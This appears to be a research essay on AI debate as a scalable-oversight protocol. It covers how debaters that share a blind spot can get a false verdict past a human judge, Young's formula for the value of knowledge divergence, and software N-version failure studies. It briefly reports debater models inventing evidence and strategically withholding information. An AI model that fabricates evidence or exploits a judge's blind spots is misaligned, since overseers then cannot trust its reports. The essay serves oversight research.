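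That shift matters more if the debater defending the truth argues less persuasively. Chen, Niu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Khan and co-authors that language models are more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. Part of this advantage may come from knowing the answer is correct. When the debaters share a blind spot, Alice could have the advantage instead, because she believes the false answer she is defending, while Bob believes the true answer he is defending is false.

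Debate with assigned sides did badly in the experiment on GPT-4's errors. One debater always argued that the response contained an error, yet the judge missed many more errors than a single model did. On a score that gives most weight to finding errors, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better single model for four of the six pairs. Chen, Niu and colleagues report that debaters invented evidence and misread the task's requirements. In some of these debates, the judge was the same model as one of the debaters, so it may have shared that debater's mistakes. The result is weak evidence about how well debate would work for an official who would recognise a flawed study.

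They also prove that competition alone doesn't guarantee improvement, because in the worst equilibrium the debaters' messages contain no information. In their model, debaters face no direct penalty for what they say, and the judge never checks a disputed claim against O. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate both include such a check.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Elasky and co-authors, which found that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge does. When the debaters share a blind spot, the judge classifies better than they do. But the official is better only at assessing a single study and could not work through all forty. Whether debate helps here depends on whether an assigned opponent brings the right study to the official's attention.

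Debaters who are assigned answers also learn which answers are possible. In the experiments above, the researchers knew the correct answer and assigned it to one debater. Real operators would not know it, and on open questions it might not occur to either copy. Operators could instead require Bob to argue that Alice's answer is wrong, whatever it is, which would at least ensure that one debater looks for a fault.

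### An experiment on errors that only the judge would catch

None of these experiments measures how often trained debaters agree on a falsehood that the judge could have caught. The studies of correlated errors don't include debates, and the studies of debate mostly report the judge's accuracy, which combines questions on which one debater knew the truth with questions on which neither did.

Researchers could separately measure how often debaters bring the decisive step or document to the judge and how often the judge recognises the shared error once shown it. They would first ask each debater for its own answer several times, without assigning a side, and keep the questions on which both consistently gave the same wrong answer. A person would check the answer key for those questions. The researchers would then show the judge the decisive step or document directly and record how often the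 judge recognised the error. Finally, they would run debates on the same questions, both with sides the debaters chose and with assigned sides, and count how often the debaters brought that step or document to the judge.

Such an experiment would need many questions. Estimating the judge's success rate to within five percentage points would require 384 shared errors. If two debaters are both wrong on 5% of questions, as the strong models in the RewardBench comparison were, the researchers would need about 7,700 questions to find that many. With a few hundred questions, they might find only ten or twenty shared errors.

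Both debaters would also have to repeat the shared error after training. Nearly all measurements of shared error come from models that were not trained to debate, on questions they did not choose. Training can push Alice towards the blind spot she shares with Bob, so a trained pair may reach its shared errors more often than the same two models would on an exam. Training may also teach Bob to notice more flaws, which would have the opposite effect.

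## What one debater with different knowledge restores

Suppose the health agency keeps Alice but replaces Bob with a model from another developer, which has learned that a sound study must count the patients who quit. Alice still records forty studies as sound. Bob disagrees with twelve of her entries and names one. The official reads that study and finds that it didn't count the patients who quit, so Alice loses. Her confidence makes no difference, because the soundness half of the doubly-efficient guarantee fixes only the critic's strategy and holds against every claimant.

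A claimant without the shared blind spot restores completeness in the same way. Suppose both original models wrongly predict that people will reject any study a manufacturer paid for, so they give up true claims that rest on such studies. If Alice instead knows that people judge these studies by their methods, she can defend such a claim. If Bob objects to one of the studies, a human reads and accepts it, and Alice wins whatever Bob believes.

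### One informed debater restores one half of the guarantee

An informed critic does not help a mistaken claimant win with a true claim, and may prevent her from winning. If the agency required only twenty-five sound studies, Alice's claim would be true, but in training the informed Bob would still win by naming one of her twelve false entries. In deployment no human rules on the objection, but the user at least learns from it that the two models predict different human answers, and can then ask a person.

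In prover-estimator debate, an informed Alice with a stable argument earns the honest reward against every Bob. An informed Bob is less certain to succeed. If he knows the correct answer to the question and to every subclaim, he can state them all with certainty. His estimates then agree with each other and with the human, so Alice earns only the opening reward, and only when her verdict is right. But a Bob who knows more than Alice about missing patients may know less about something else. In the prime-number debate, an Alice who could factor *N* would profit if Bob could not.

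Two copies of one model avoid that problem because each knows what the other knows. The soundness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumes that Bob can query Alice's strategy while working out his estimates. With two different models, operators would have to give Bob this access, and he could then draw on Alice's knowledge as well as his own.

### Ability and effort

A debater without the shared blind spot may still fall short of what the theorems require. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest critic must predict people correctly throughout the computation. Suppose the new Bob recognises the twelve flawed studies but also wrongly rejects six sound ones. He then disagrees with eighteen of Alice's entries and cannot tell which of his objections are right. If he picks one at random for each debate, he wins two debates in three, and a majority over repeated debates gives the right verdict.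 If he wrongly rejected twenty sound studies, he would win only 12 debates in 32, and repetition would make the wrong verdict more likely.

The critic also needs enough time to read the whole record. A critic who can read only a few entries does no better than a judge who checks entries at random, and can easily miss a single decisive error.

Completeness in prover-estimator debate requires a single prover who can answer every subquestion. A group of specialists who each know part of the subject qualifies only if they can act as one prover. If Alice understands missing patients but misjudges how doctors assigned the treatment, she does not meet this requirement on any review where both matter.

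### How much a second model's knowledge could add

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for the benefit of debating with a model that has different knowledge. Young represents every possible output as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the direction the judge prefers as an arrow *w* of length 1. An output's score is how far it extends along *w*. Each model can produce only outputs in its own subspace, a flat slice through the space, such as a plane in three dimensions. The best score a model can reach alone is the length of *w*'s projection, or shadow, onto that subspace.

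Young assumes that a debate can reach any combination of what the two models can represent. Let *K* be the better model's score alone, and let η be the length of *w*'s shadow on the directions that only the other model supplies. Those directions are at right angles to the better model's subspace, so by Pythagoras's theorem the pooled score is √(*K*² + η²), and the advantage of debate is

Δ = √(*K*² + η²) − *K*.

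If *K* is 0.8 and η is 0.1, the pooled score is 0.806 and debate adds only 0.006. If *K* and η are both 0.6, the pooled score is 0.849 and debate adds 0.249. When η is small compared with *K*, the advantage is roughly η²/(2*K*), so a little private knowledge adds very little, and doubling it roughly quadruples the advantage. When η is much larger than *K*, the advantage approaches η.

If the two subspaces are identical, η and Δ are both 0. Debate then does no better than reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model criticises its own output against written principles. Irving and colleagues recommended identical weights because they make the debaters equally strong, but Young argues that they also remove debate's advantage.

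Some of *w* may lie outside both subspaces, and no debate between the two models can recover that part. In the example with *K* and η at 0.6, it has length 0.53. It resembles a shared inability, because neither model can represent the better answer. A third model could supply some of the missing part, though Young shows that the same amount of new knowledge adds less as the debaters' combined score rises.

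### Testing the result for identical models

Young's Δ is zero for a debate between two copies of a model, but this result depends on how Young defines the benefit of debate. The lone model used for comparison trains against the judge's true preferences and finds the best output it can represent, so it has no deliberate lies for an opponent to deter. Debate between copies is partly meant to deter such lies. A Bob with the same weights as Alice can still expose any false entry that both models know people would reject. Δ omits this benefit because it measures only the knowledge Bob adds.

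Other assumptions make Δ an upper limit on what debate adds. Young assumes that both debaters play optimally and that the judge scores perfectly, but notes that trained debaters may not find optimal strategies. Young also assumes a linear score, whereas real standards often have thresholds. In the drug review, rejecting one more study changes nothing when forty appear sound, but it reverses the verdict when exactly thirty do.

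Young also infers that the advantage vanishes as models become more alike. That holds in the special case where *w* is equally aligned with the matching directions in the two subspaces, but not in general. In our counterexample, each model's subspace is a single line, the lines are one degree apart, and *w* lies in the plane that contains both. The models could score 0.60 and 0.61 alone, but together their lines span the plane, so the pooled score is 1 and Δ is about 0.39. Δ stays near 0.4 as the angle shrinks and drops to zero only when the lines coincide. To reach the pooled score, the debaters would have to amplify the difference between them about 45 times, which seems implausible in a real exchange of arguments. The example suggests that the formula is unreliable for models that are nearly copies.

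### When rivalry stops debaters from combining what they know

Some flaws can be seen only by combining two pieces of information. Alice might know how many patients quit each trial, while Bob might know that they quit because the drug was not helping. Young constructs a game in which debaters who compete too hard never combine such pieces. Both debaters receive the score of their joint answer, and each receives a bonus λ for arguing only for its own position.

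Suppose the joint answer scores 0.85 if both debaters share what they know, 0.6 if neither does, and 0.3 if only one does. Alice moves first. When λ is 0.2, she earns 0.85 if both share and 0.8 (0.6 plus λ) if both hold back, so she shares and Bob does too. When λ is 0.3, she earns 0.9 if both hold back, so she holds back. Bob then does the same, although he would have shared if she had. Alice switches from sharing to holding back when λ exceeds 0.25, the difference between the scores when both share and when neither does.

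This result weakens the case for pairing two specialists and expecting rivalry to expose a flaw that neither could demonstrate alone. It does not carry over directly to the debates in the theorems, which are zero-sum and give the debaters no joint score. It also does not affect an informed Bob in the drug review, who can show that a study is flawed without Alice's help and wins by doing so.

### Why separately built systems fail on the same questions

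Engineers faced a similar problem when they tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the programs generally don't fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

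The model starts with a population of programs that people might write to one specification. For each input *x*, θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so their probability of failing together on a random input is the mean of θ². If their failures were independent, it would be the square of the mean of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is zero only if practically every input is equally hard.

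The same calculation applies to models and questions. Suppose θ is 0.5 on a tenth of questions and 0 on the rest. A random model is then wrong on 5% of questions, and two copies of a model that always repeats its answers are both wrong on the same 5%. Two random models are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, so replacing Bob with a randomly chosen model halves the shared errors. If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05², or 0.25%, which is a twentieth of the rate for copies. Models share more errors than independence would predict even without common training data, as long as questions differ in difficulty.

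Eckhardt and Lee count two failures on the same input as coincident even if the outputs differ. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same, but wrong answers to an open question may differ. The debaters can then dispute them, so the mean of θ² can overstate how often errors go unchallenged.

A debate can also do better than a vote on very hard questions. If θ is 0.6, the majority of a large group of models is almost certainly wrong, and adding models makes a wrong majority more likely. A debate needs only one participant who can point to the error, as long as the judge can confirm it. The chance that five randomly chosen models all miss the error is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If θ is 1, every model misses the error, so adding models doesn't help.

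### Twenty-seven programs, and forty-eight more

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran them all on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs succeeded on more than 99.9% of these tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent (a figure we calculated from their test statistic). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

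All the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred in programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults they found occurred in two or more programs. For instance, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible orders of the points. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson caution that their result concerns one application and that voting among programs may still help, though less than it would if the programs failed independently.

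A shared misconception doesn't always cause failures on the same tests. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail the same test only eight times. Two debaters with the same misconception may therefore still disagree on some questions and bring them to the judge.

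Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using five AI coding tools and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Forty-eight programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of them failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in computing the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

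Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. If Alice had written one of the other 21, and Bob's program had been chosen at random from the remaining 47, there would have been a 57% chance that Bob's never failed. Using a different coding tool helped much less when both programs were faulty. They failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same tool and in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. Most of the benefit of a new Bob would therefore come from the chance that he did not make the mistake at all.

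### Choosing the second debater

The table compares possible replacements for Bob when Alice is wrong on half of the hard questions, which make up a tenth of the total. The rates for the copy and the random model follow from the example above. The other rates are invented to show what each option would have to achieve.

| Bob | Chance that he misses an error of Alice's | Shared errors, as a share of all questions |
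|---|---|---|
| A copy that repeats Alice's answers | 100% | 5% |
| A random model from the same population | 50% | 2.5% |
| A model whose training data cover most of the hard questions | 20% | 1% |
| A model with a tool that settles four-fifths of the hard questions | 10% | 0.5% |
| A human who reads every entry | 5% | 0.25% |
| A human who reads one entry in eight | 88% | 4.4% |

Using a debater from another model family gives a new draw from the population but leaves θ unchanged. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of using different models, testing twelve of them on 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would give, compared with 44% for a vote among solutions from different models. Changing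 the prompt made almost no difference, so telling a copy of Alice to think unconventionally is a poor substitute for using a different model.

The stronger models in that study had more distinctive failures, unlike the strong models in most of the exam comparisons. None of the twelve models was among the largest systems, and the experiment used votes, not debates. Even so, a model of similar strength from a new family is probably worth trying first, since it can be chosen without knowing what the blind spot is.

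Different training data can change θ itself. If Alice and Bob come from populations with different failure rates θ_A and θ_B, they fail together at the mean of θ_A × θ_B. This can fall below the independent rate if questions that are hard for one population are easy for the other. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, likewise shows that different development methods reduce joint failures. For the drug review, developers could train Bob on published critiques of clinical trials. More medical papers of the usual kind might not help, because many could omit, without comment, the patients who quit. Young expects differently fine-tuned versions of one base model to differ in only a few directions, and models with separate pre-training data to differ in more. In either case, developers cannot choose data to correct a blind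 spot they have not discovered.

Tools lower θ on the questions they answer, whatever the models believe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate about a piece of software in which Alice relies on a library's documentation and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. If Bob can query the live system, he doesn't have to guess which version it runs. In the drug review, a program could compare the number of patients who began each trial with the number in the final count. This would reveal missing patients, but Bob would still have to recognise that their absence mattered. Unlike private knowledge, a reliable tool is most useful when both debaters have it. If Alice also had the tool in the table, her own errors would fall from 5% to 1%, while shared errors would stay at 0.5%.

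A human critic has the lowest θ on questions about human judgement, because O is defined by what people would answer. If 5% of methodologists would call a flawed study sound, a randomly chosen methodologist misses the flaw 5% of the time. But the critic quickly loses this advantage when short of time, as the last row of the table shows. Developers could save the critic's time by sending them only the entries on which two models disagree, but that would leave out every error the models share.
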